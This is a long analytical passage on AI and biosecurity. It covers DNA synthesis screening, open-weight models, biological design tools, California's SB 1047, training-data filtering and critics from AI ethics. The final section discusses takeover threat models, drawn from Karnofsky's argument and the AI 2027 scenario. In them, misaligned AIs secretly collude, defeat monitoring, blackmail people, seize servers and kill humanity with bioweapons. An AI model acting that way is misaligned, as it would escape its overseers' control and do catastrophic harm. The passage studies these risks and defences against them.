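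### What screening leaves open

DNA synthesis screening is a downstream safeguard against misuse of any AI model, but its value depends on how well it works. Its coverage is hard to judge. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, wrote in 2026 that firms with roughly 80% of the world's synthesis capacity screen voluntarily. Cerles and colleagues cited an estimate that only 15% of suppliers do. Both figures could be right if most of the suppliers that don't screen are small. Those suppliers matter more for security than the 80% figure, which is relevant to companies worried about being undercut.

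Screening also cannot stop an attacker who never orders DNA. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s, and failed despite having members with advanced degrees and a budget in the millions of dollars. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the case to show how much expertise such a project used to need. Better advice might have helped Aum, and screening would not have stopped it because it did not rely on synthetic DNA.

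Critics of the downstream argument focus on the advice that models can give. In the Center for AI Safety's *Biosecurity and AI*, guest author Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, rejected the claim that models add little because their information is already public. He wrote that a search engine returns ten pages loosely related to a topic, while a chatbot can find the exact piece of information the user needs, even if they don't know how to ask for it. He added that a future model might watch an experiment through a camera and point out mistakes. Newman wanted comprehensive DNA screening, but also wanted developers to leave certain biological knowledge out of public chatbots and to test models before releasing them.

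Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor more generally in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He thought some interventions belong in the model and others in the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that defenses against misuse must *primarily* be outside models, not that work on models is useless. CSIS likewise treats model safeguards and DNA synthesis as separate chokepoints, neither sufficient alone. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the law should require model safeguards.

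Rob Carlson, who has written about the biotechnology industry for many years, called it a "hallucination" that restricting access to DNA synthesis would improve security (Carlson 2024, *Written Comments for Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology*). He argued that such rules create perverse incentives because the technology is already widely distributed. Defenders of open weights make a similar argument about AI models, so anyone who rejects model limits on these grounds but supports DNA screening needs to explain the difference. The best answer is probably that copying a model costs almost nothing, whereas a DNA supplier has to make a physical product and deliver it to someone. That answer becomes less convincing as benchtop synthesizers improve.

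### Biological design tools

The public-information argument is weakest for biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to predict or design DNA sequences and proteins. A chatbot mostly repeats what people have already written, but NTIA noted that a design tool can create new information. These tools have great medical value, and their developers often publish them in full, as scientists normally do.

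In *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, Stewart reported on a review of biological design tools by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The reviewers rated 13 tools high-risk and in need of immediate action, and eight of those were open source. Stewart also reported that only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025. He had worked for Open Philanthropy, which has funded both organizations, but anyone can easily check whether the tools are open source.

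Someone worried about misuse will conclude from this result that scientists should stop publishing the most dangerous tools. A defender of open weights can answer that eight of them are already public, and that only better screening still works against those. This is true only if screening can recognize what the tools produce. CSIS counts 63 agents on the main federal list, and about 150 when it includes export controls. A supplier that checks only against such lists could miss an organism too new to be on them. In 2025, CSIS judged that designing such an organism was well beyond the best AI systems, and researchers showed that suppliers could patch their software to catch most sequences that existing tools had disguised.

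Safeguards inside these tools have worked no better than those in chatbots. The developers of Evo, a model that designs DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. According to the Johns Hopkins center, someone fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of a family of human viruses less than a month after its release. The work was probably harmless, because that family is a common carrier for gene therapy, but it showed that others can quickly undo a developer's choice once the weights are public.

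### Where agreement ended in California

The disagreement over developers' duties reached the California legislature in February 2024, when State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". The first harm listed was a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

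Wiener's bill made some allowance for open models. Developers had to be able to shut down the copies of a model they controlled, but no others. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which made a version of the marginal-risk test part of the bill. It required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to check who their customers were, much as DNA suppliers do.

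These changes did not satisfy most defenders of open weights. A developer would still have been responsible for many versions of its model fine-tuned by other people, and the developer of an open model cannot control what those people do. Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models for research, wrote jointly to Wiener about the bill's effect on openness. Meta, LeCun and OpenAI opposed the bill outright. OpenAI, which keeps its leading models closed, argued that such rules should be federal. Bengio supported the bill, and a sister organization of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Anthropic asked for amendments, received some, and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

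Several politicians who favored biological safeguards still opposed the bill. Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. One was Anna Eshoo, who had co-written an early bill for mandatory DNA screening. Another was Ro Khanna, whose biotechnology commission proposed the following spring that a federal body enforce screening. Their positions were consistent, because they thought a law for DNA suppliers addressed a known danger, while a law for AI developers might stop companies from releasing open models.

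OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In June 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a letter asking Congress to impose legal obligations on DNA suppliers.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it applied to the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and ignored smaller, specialized models that might be just as dangerous. His first objection resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context. His second would apply well to biological design tools, most of which cost far less than $100 million to train, but it implies more regulation of models. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report serious incidents.

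### Removing knowledge before release

EleutherAI then worked with the British government's AI Security Institute on a safeguard that would leave the weights open. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would resist tampering better if it had never learned the dangerous material. They noted that users could undo existing safeguards with at most a few hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the model's weights.

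The team filtered the training data in two stages. Software first searched every document for terms associated with hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two such terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training set. A small AI classifier, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, could then select which of the rest to exclude. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded everything flagged in the first stage, about 8% of the documents in the main training set.

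They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering, each on 550 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). They measured hazardous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. The filtered models did poorly on this test but about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

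The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. This suggests that fine-tuning usually defeats those safeguards because the knowledge is still in the model, and that adding it for the first time takes much more training.

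The method has serious limits, several of which O'Brien and colleagues reported. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies with a question, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this problem. But every combination they tested failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information. They concluded that developers need several layers of defense.

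The models were also small and weak by the standards of 2025. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the hazardous-biology questions correctly, on a test where random guessing would get a quarter right. A much more capable model might infer some of the filtered material from the general biology left in its training data. Filtering also withholds this knowledge from legitimate users such as virologists. Developers could give vetted laboratories an unfiltered version, as Newman had suggested for closed models, but they would then have to keep that version from leaking.

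Even so, filtering training data is the most promising compromise so far between people worried about misuse and defenders of open weights. It avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a model cannot judge a user's purpose, because the developer decides in advance what the model will know. Nobody has to monitor users or keep weights secret. Hugging Face had endorsed a similar idea in its 2024 comment, citing developers who removed malicious software from their training data. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI co-wrote both *Deep Ignorance* and Kapoor's paper on marginal risk. But filtering protects only models that developers have yet to train, and only if they choose to do it. O'Brien's team cited earlier research that put open models six to twelve months behind closed ones, which leaves little time to persuade every developer.

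### Open weights in China

Many of the developers who would need persuading are Chinese. ChinaTalk reports that leading Chinese models match Western ones on tests of biological knowledge with military or terrorist uses but have much less effective safeguards. In February 2025, Dario Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other Anthropic had tested and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information. Amodei runs a competitor, but CSIS also cited tests in which DeepSeek's R1 was easier to trick than Western models.

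In their paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers warned that users could fine-tune a public model in ways that compromise its safety protections. DeepSeek continued to release its weights. Also that September, a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that listed AI's potential to spread knowledge of biological weapons among its concerns. Chinese developers and officials therefore seem to accept the first step of the downstream argument, as Western defenders of open weights do, but they have not necessarily endorsed the last.

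The evidence of Chinese support for screening comes mainly from DNA companies and biosecurity researchers. BGI joined the industry's screening consortium in 2017, and GenScript is also a member. A 2026 ChinaTalk article says that Chinese researchers are raising the subject more often. At the time of the article, China had no national requirement to screen orders, although parts of its Biosecurity Law could plausibly support one. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, so an American law would not directly reach a large share of the market.

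ChinaTalk argued that screening suits China particularly well because its government wants Chinese companies to keep releasing open models, and so has more need of a safeguard that does not depend on those models. DNA providers would bear the cost instead of AI developers. The newsletter wanted the United States and China to discuss screening in their talks on AI. Each country could require its own DNA providers to screen for its own reasons and then show the other what it had done, so neither would have to trust the other's promises about AI models. Screening would be easier to agree on because neither government would have to settle whether open weights are dangerous, but it would leave the models unchanged.

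## How AI ethics and fairness researchers received the bioweapon warnings

Defenders of open weights had a practical reason to care about screening DNA orders, because it offered an alternative to limits on AI models. Researchers on AI ethics and fairness had no such reason, and most of what they wrote about catastrophe was criticism of the people predicting it. Their criticism contains four different complaints. A critic may doubt that AI helps anyone make a weapon, think that other harms should come first, distrust the people giving the warning, or object to the safeguard they propose. Someone can hold any of these views without the others, and only the last is a reason to oppose synthesis screening.

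### Doubt about the threat

Alex Hanna, director of research at Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender expressed the doubt most bluntly. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, first published in Scientific American in August 2023, they wrote that language models produce fluent text without understanding it. They compared the models to Magic 8 Balls, the fortune-telling toys whose answers people interpret for themselves. They also called many of the companies' publications junk science, arguing that outsiders could not reproduce the results and that the tests did not measure what the companies said they did.

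Hanna and Bender barely discussed biology. They came closest when they mocked the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July 2023 to reduce "the most significant sources of AI risks", a phrase they read as hinting at a theoretical apocalypse. The White House announcement gave biosecurity and cybersecurity as its examples of these sources.

The comparison with a Magic 8 Ball is out of date, since OpenAI's o3 has outscored virologists on questions from their own specialties. But Hanna and Bender also warned that people mistake plausible text for reliable information, and the novices in Hong's laboratory trial did receive a good deal of wrong advice from the models of 2025.

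A more patient version of the same doubt appeared in June 2025 at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in AI. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, asked whether the published evidence justified the attention that governments and companies were giving to biological risk. They found four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack:

| Study | Participants | Compared with the internet alone? | Result |
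|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | 9 to 12 students | No | Potential for uplift |
| RAND | 45 people of varied expertise | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI | 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates | Yes | No statistically significant uplift |
| Anthropic, on Claude 3 | Not published | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four. Peppin and colleagues concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. They asked researchers to study the whole chain of steps from intention to attack, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, instead of testing only a model's knowledge.

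Peppin and colleagues' conclusion soon went out of date. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* first circulated in December 2024, and *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that OpenAI had reversed its assessment by April 2025. Their advice has held up better. Hong's trial was partly the kind of study they wanted, and it gave the doubters some support. Screening also addresses access to materials, one of the steps they thought researchers were neglecting.

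The paper does not represent the verdict of fairness researchers as a group. Two of its thirteen authors worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organization that studies AI's effects on society, and could reasonably speak for them. Four worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell AI models and have a commercial interest in reassuring governments. Sayash Kapoor was another author.

Doubts about whether language models make bioweapons more likely are not an argument against screening DNA orders. Peppin and colleagues quote the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which said in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon. Fifteen months later the same commission asked Congress for a federal body to enforce screening of DNA orders.

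### Which harms should come first

The complaint about priority is more common, and it does not require any view about what chatbots can do. Its best-known statement is a reply to the pause letter by Bender, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had criticized the race toward ever-larger language models in their 2021 paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". The reply, which DAIR (2023) published three days after the letter appeared, listed the harms the letter had left out: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The four wanted companies to disclose their training data and to answer for whatever their products produce. Mitchell gave the moral argument in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't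 have."

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that a fixation on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has displaced discussion of military AI whose use in surveillance and target selection is already killing people. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal. The paper's main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that relied on personal data and, in their account, facilitated a large number of civilian deaths in Gaza. None of these is a general-purpose model, as they acknowledge, but contractors were already offering such models to the Pentagon for similar work.

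Khlaaf and colleagues then argue that this fixation produced bad policy. President Biden's order on AI required companies to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model passed the threshold in 2024, so the requirement missed the military uses that worried them. Officials were also considering limits on the release of model weights. Khlaaf and colleagues thought these limits futile, because an attacker can extract training data from a closed model, or imitate the model, by querying it. They would rather keep personal data out of training sets, because that data makes commercial models useful for finding and tracking people.

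The point about extraction is the weakest part of the argument in *Mind the Gap*, since one of the attacks it cites recovered only part of a commercial model. Its case on priority is stronger now than when it was written. In July 2025, after Biden's reporting rule had lapsed, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *Mind the Gap* does not mention DNA synthesis screening, although Biden's executive order also called for it. The paper's criticisms would not apply to screening, because checking DNA orders does not involve setting a computing threshold or keeping model weights secret.

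Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, make a philosophical objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They criticize arguments that multiply a tiny probability of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people. This calculation makes any present injustice look negligible, and they think it is falsely precise because there is no data on how often AI destroys civilizations. They add that the resulting priorities suit AI companies, which can fund research on a distant catastrophe without changing how they make money today.

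This objection is much weaker when the catastrophe is a pandemic, because people can care about pandemics without counting unborn generations. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and in the United States it killed Black, Hispanic and Native American people at much higher rates than white people of the same age. A fairness researcher could argue for biological safeguards on those grounds alone. The remark about companies is harder to answer, because an AI company that endorses DNA screening is endorsing a measure that others would pay for.

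### Testing the distraction argument

The complaint about priority usually comes with a factual claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. *Nature*'s editors made this claim in 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it needs to be before it deserves discussion. That may well be right, but the discussion could still draw attention away from present harm.

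*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online survey experiments on whether warnings of existential risk from AI distract people from its present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, another 3,000 people that May, half of them British, and 4,800 more Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with a few introductory lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read the same number about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

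Participants then rated AI's dangers. If the distraction argument were correct, people who had just read about catastrophe should have worried less about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In February, they instead rated AI's capability to cause such harms 0.18 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. The strongest support for the argument came from the May experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses (P = 0.051). The larger June experiment did not reproduce the drop, and participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

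Some readers overstated this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cited it and said the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones. Her participants read five headlines once, and the experiments measured what members of the public worry about. A person can worry about both kinds of risk more easily than a foundation can fund work on both with the same money or a committee can hold hearings on both in the same hour.

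There are examples of an effect on money and official attention, but no comparable test. Müller and Spielkamp point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. They also mention a fellow it placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, a year before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Politico had reported on such fellowships in 2023. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) describes similar influence in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning to the European Parliament. A year later Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the warning, was chairing one of the groups drafting the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

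The warnings reached people with power, but it is much less clear whether they displaced other concerns. Most of the high-risk rules in the European Union's AI Act cover areas such as hiring, credit and policing, though the Commission had proposed these in 2021, before the warnings became prominent. To show displacement, one would need to know what Open Philanthropy or Senator Heinrich would have done without the warnings, and there is no comparison group from which to infer this.

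### Distrust of those who give the warning

Some critics care less about the content of a warning than about who benefits from it. This distrust follows an earlier dispute at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell led a team on ethical AI when they worked on the Stochastic Parrots paper. Gebru left over the paper in December 2020 (she says Google fired her, while Google called it a resignation), and Google fired Mitchell two months later. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society made a more general argument in an introduction to a journal issue on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, they argued that the wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

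Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the fullest statement of this distrust in that journal issue. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarizes their thesis. They trace the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any intellectual task, to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that the movements have kept many of that tradition's discriminatory attitudes, and that AI builders use the language of safety to evade accountability for systems that harm marginalized people.

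The paper also makes an engineering argument that matters more for biology. Engineers normally show that a product is safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Gebru and Torres think nobody can do this for a system with no defined use, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. On this view, a company warning that its chatbot might help a terrorist is describing a consequence of its own decision to build a product for everything. The obvious remedy is to build narrower products, which the companies giving the warnings have not proposed.

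Bender has kept to her position. She and Hanna expanded their article into a book, *The AI Con* (2025), in which they argue that people who expect AI to save humanity and people who expect it to end humanity share the same inflated idea of the technology. In Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), she joked that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money".

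The argument that the warnings are publicity has some merit, because a company that calls its model dangerous is also telling investors that the model is powerful. But Anthropic and OpenAI also added restrictions that can inconvenience paying customers, which a company interested only in publicity would not have needed to do. The argument from eugenics is an even weaker guide to biological risk, because people can hold a true belief for discreditable reasons, and the origins of effective altruism have no bearing on whether a novice can grow a virus.

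The distrust is mostly misplaced when applied to synthesis screening, because DNA companies and federal officials took up screening years before AI companies or their donors did. But the Stochastic Parrots authors do have reason to question how far reliance on screening should go. They wrote in 2023 that the companies that build tools are responsible for making them safe, while screening puts the work on DNA suppliers and their customers. Someone who accepts that principle can support screening as an addition to developers' duties but should object when anyone offers it as a replacement, as some defenders of open weights do.

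### Fairness and privacy in screening

Screening DNA customers raises questions that fairness researchers have long studied in other settings, most obviously who gets flagged. Customer screening involves a judgment about a person, whereas software that compares an order with known pathogens treats every buyer alike.

Name matching has gone wrong elsewhere. In 2011 a car dealer in California refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because the credit bureau TransUnion had matched his name to one on a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and his class action covered 8,185 people the company had flagged the same way. DNA suppliers also check customers against government lists of barred parties. A careful supplier will look at the address and institution as well, but a buyer with a common name and no well-known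 employer is still more likely to face a delay.

In 2004, the wife of Steve Kurtz, an artist who taught at the University at Buffalo, died in her sleep. Emergency workers noticed laboratory equipment in the house and told the police, who called in the FBI. Kurtz had been growing harmless bacteria for an exhibition about biotechnology. Prosecutors never charged him with bioterrorism, but they charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge did not dismiss the case until 2008. Nobody had screened an order in his case, but it shows what can happen when investigators encounter an amateur with an unusual purpose, and under NSTM-6 screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities.

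Automation will probably make such errors easier to make and harder to notice. AI assistance can make checking a customer much cheaper, but it also turns customer screening into an algorithmic decision about people, with the familiar risks. The monthly test run by NIST and three non-profits measures how software labels sequences, not how suppliers treat buyers. A fairness audit would compare how often suppliers refuse legitimate customers of different nationalities, or from different kinds of institution, or make them wait a long time. Suppliers would have to record and share those outcomes before anyone could run such an audit.

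Privacy is partly a technical problem. A sequence can reveal what a company or a rival laboratory is working on, so researchers do not want strangers reading their orders. SecureDNA, a free screening system developed by a group that includes Kevin Esvelt, encrypts each order so that its servers can check it against a list of hazards without revealing the sequence. The same design keeps the list secret. Encryption does not hide the customer's name or the records that suppliers must keep. People who fear that the government will use those records for other purposes need a legal limit on their use.

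Researchers outside well-known institutions may find it harder to get access because their legitimacy is harder to prove. A supplier can confirm within minutes that someone works at Stanford, because the university's website lists its staff. It takes longer to confirm that a volunteer at a community laboratory, or a researcher at a small hospital in a country the reviewer does not know, has a legitimate use for part of a virus. A supplier with thin margins may find it easier to decline the order. The reusable credential that Sentinel Bio is supporting could help if its issuer accepts evidence other than a university post. The FBI's contact with amateurs is a partial precedent. A few years after the bureau investigated Kurtz, its agents began attending community biologists' meetings and getting to know them, which gave some amateurs a way to vouch for themselves, though others disliked the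 attention.

NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern, and whoever controls that list decides which research attracts scrutiny. Publishing the full list could help an attacker, so a customer whose order is refused may not be able to learn exactly why, which makes an error hard to contest. Foreign researchers have even less influence. If their supplier wants to sell to American grantees, it must apply an American list, and it may well apply that list to every customer. The Stochastic Parrots authors argued in 2023 that the people most affected by AI should have a say in decisions about it. Here, that would mean an appeals process, and seats for community laboratories and poorer countries wherever officials discuss the list.

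These arguments, which have come mainly from biosecurity specialists, DNA suppliers, amateur biologists and artists, are about how to screen, and most have remedies that would leave the safeguard intact. Rob Carlson, a writer on the biotechnology industry, rejected controls on DNA synthesis most flatly. The Stochastic Parrots authors' reply, Hanna and Bender's article and *Mind the Gap* do not discuss screening, though their authors have the expertise to examine the customer checks.

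### What silence can mean

The reply to the pause letter gives a reason not to count this lack of opposition as agreement. It condemned the letter's framing but openly agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, which the researchers who wrote the reply had proposed themselves. Since they were willing to endorse measures in a document they considered dangerous, they would probably have said so if they strongly favored DNA screening. They are equally willing to attack what they dislike, so they probably don't strongly oppose it either.

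Lack of interest seems the most likely explanation. TIME described DAIR's research as following two tracks: the conditions of the poorly paid workers AI depends on, and the ideologies of people trying to build AGI. Neither leads naturally to studying how DNA companies handle orders. Most of the texts that define the camp's view of catastrophe also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI developers added precautions for biology, and some of the writers may have changed their minds about the risk since then.

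Lack of contact between AI safety and AI ethics researchers may also have affected how the warnings were received. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied coauthorship in the two fields. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from about 102,000 presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the selected papers used the keywords of both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. A chain of no more than five collaborations connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the field labels at random.

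The separation is real but less dramatic than Roytburg and Miller suggest. They emphasize how much the links between the fields depend on a few people, but most of that concentration reflects the general shape of the network. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, and the figure was still 52.9% with random labels. By their own keyword measure, 51% of the authors with two or more papers had worked on both subjects. They also measured co-authorship rather than citation, so their data would not directly link researchers who read one another closely but never write together.

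Biosecurity specialists also mostly publish outside AI ethics and fairness conferences. A fairness researcher would have to enter two other fields, AI safety and biology, to join a discussion of DNA orders.

Kapoor is an easy but misleading stand-in for the ethics camp. He has published at FAccT, criticizes exaggerated claims about AI, and signed the June 2026 letter for mandatory screening. But he mainly asks how much risk AI adds to what already exists, which good evidence could settle. Gebru and Bender ask who profits from a technology and who is harmed by it, and they would keep asking even if every laboratory trial found uplift. Kapoor's signature shows that a prominent skeptic of AI hype can support a legal requirement to screen DNA orders, but it isn't evidence of what Gebru or Bender thinks of one.

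## The AI 2027 scenario and the case for biodefense against a misaligned AI

The misalignment camp has a more direct interest in biological safeguards than AI ethics researchers do. An AI that wanted to escape human control would need some way to act on the physical world, and several writers in this camp name disease as one. A pandemic would kill people without damaging computers. On a 2025 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity program, said that an AI might gamble on attacking humanity with biological weapons and rebuilding afterwards. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that even the threat of such weapons would strengthen an AI that was bargaining for its survival, though he admitted that all this was rather speculative.

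Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had made the general argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asked whether AI systems could win if they turned on people, leaving aside why they would and without assuming that they would be much cleverer than humans. He estimated that a company that had just trained the first AI able to do any remote worker's job could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies through promises or blackmail, and obtain servers that nobody would switch off. They might then build robots, take over computer systems or develop advanced weapons, and he gives a biological weapon as his example.

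People run the power stations, so an AI that killed everyone too early would soon lose its electricity. The attack makes sense only once robots can do that work.

### The race ending

In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, blogger Scott Alexander and several colleagues published AI 2027, a detailed forecast in the form of a story. In one of its two endings, an American company called OpenBrain keeps racing against China despite signs that its AI is misaligned. The American and Chinese AIs secretly strike a deal at humanity's expense and create a joint successor, Consensus-1, which soon controls a vast robot economy. In 2030, Consensus-1 decides that people are an impediment and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

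The biological attack in AI 2027 takes up only a few lines of a very long scenario, and by then people have already lost control of the AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call December 2027 "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of keeping control. After that, officials rely on the AI for advice, the military has given it weapons to build, and the systems meant to monitor it no longer work.

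Warnings about bioweapons also appear earlier in the story, where they weaken later warnings about misalignment. People remember predictions that AI would help someone make such weapons, see that no attack came, and dismiss those who are now worried about the AI itself. The misuse and misalignment camps take this risk when they make their cases together, as they often do. If the predicted misuse does not happen, perhaps because safeguards worked, the public may stop listening to warnings about misalignment.

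### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had been arguing for defensive technology since 2023. That November he published "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen wanted to speed up technology in general, while Buterin favored the kinds that make people harder to attack, an approach he calls d/acc, for defensive (or decentralized) acceleration. A summary of Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, lists biodefense as one of his four categories, with vaccine platforms among its examples. In a January 2025 essay, which Bitcoinist quoted, he imagined a near future in which a disease that might once have been five times worse than Covid "turns out to be a non-issue", thanks to open-source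 air monitoring and vaccines that people can update immediately.

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applied this program to the race ending. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he set aside both that argument and the question of whether such an AI would be dangerous by default. He objected that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. In the same forecast, medicine cures cancer and even aging by 2029, and he argued that a civilization capable of this should also be able to protect itself from a virus.

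He named three kinds of protection that people are already developing. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light can clean indoor air. With continuous testing, people could learn within hours that they are infected, or detect an unknown virus in the environment. New treatments could strengthen the immune system in general instead of preparing it for one disease.

Buterin then estimated their combined effect on a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak shrinks when this number is below one. He supposed that better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt quarantine by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied, these give a factor of 18, and he put the likely range at 10 to 20. He thought this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

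Buterin's claim about measles holds only near the top of his range. Estimates of the disease's reproduction number usually run from 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 leaves about 0.7 to 1, but dividing by 10 leaves 1.2 to 1.8, and the disease would still spread. His three factors are also illustrations, not measurements, and they multiply fully only if each measure works independently of the others. Still, a disease that kept spreading would spread more slowly, which would give people more time to notice it.

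He did not promise that people would win. A full biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, he wrote, and his argument about viruses did not cover insect-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules). But an AI already in a comfortable position has a lot to lose from a failed attack, so it might not try if it expected even partial failure. This is deterrence by denial, a phrase Snyder-Beattie also used when he told Wiblin how defenses against pandemics might make biological weapons less attractive to future AI systems.

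Buterin set three conditions for success. First, local authorities, human or AI, must control physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. Second, that AI must be unable to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking them. Third, it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody prepares. He argued that the second and third conditions are achievable, partly because people could have their own loyal AI advisers, only slightly less capable than the AI trying to deceive them.

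### The replies

Kokotajlo reposted the essay on LessWrong that July as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) and answered it point by point. He accepted much of it in the discussion that followed. He expected real events to be messier than his story and agreed that longer timelines would leave more room for defenses. He even agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack, including one with bioweapons.

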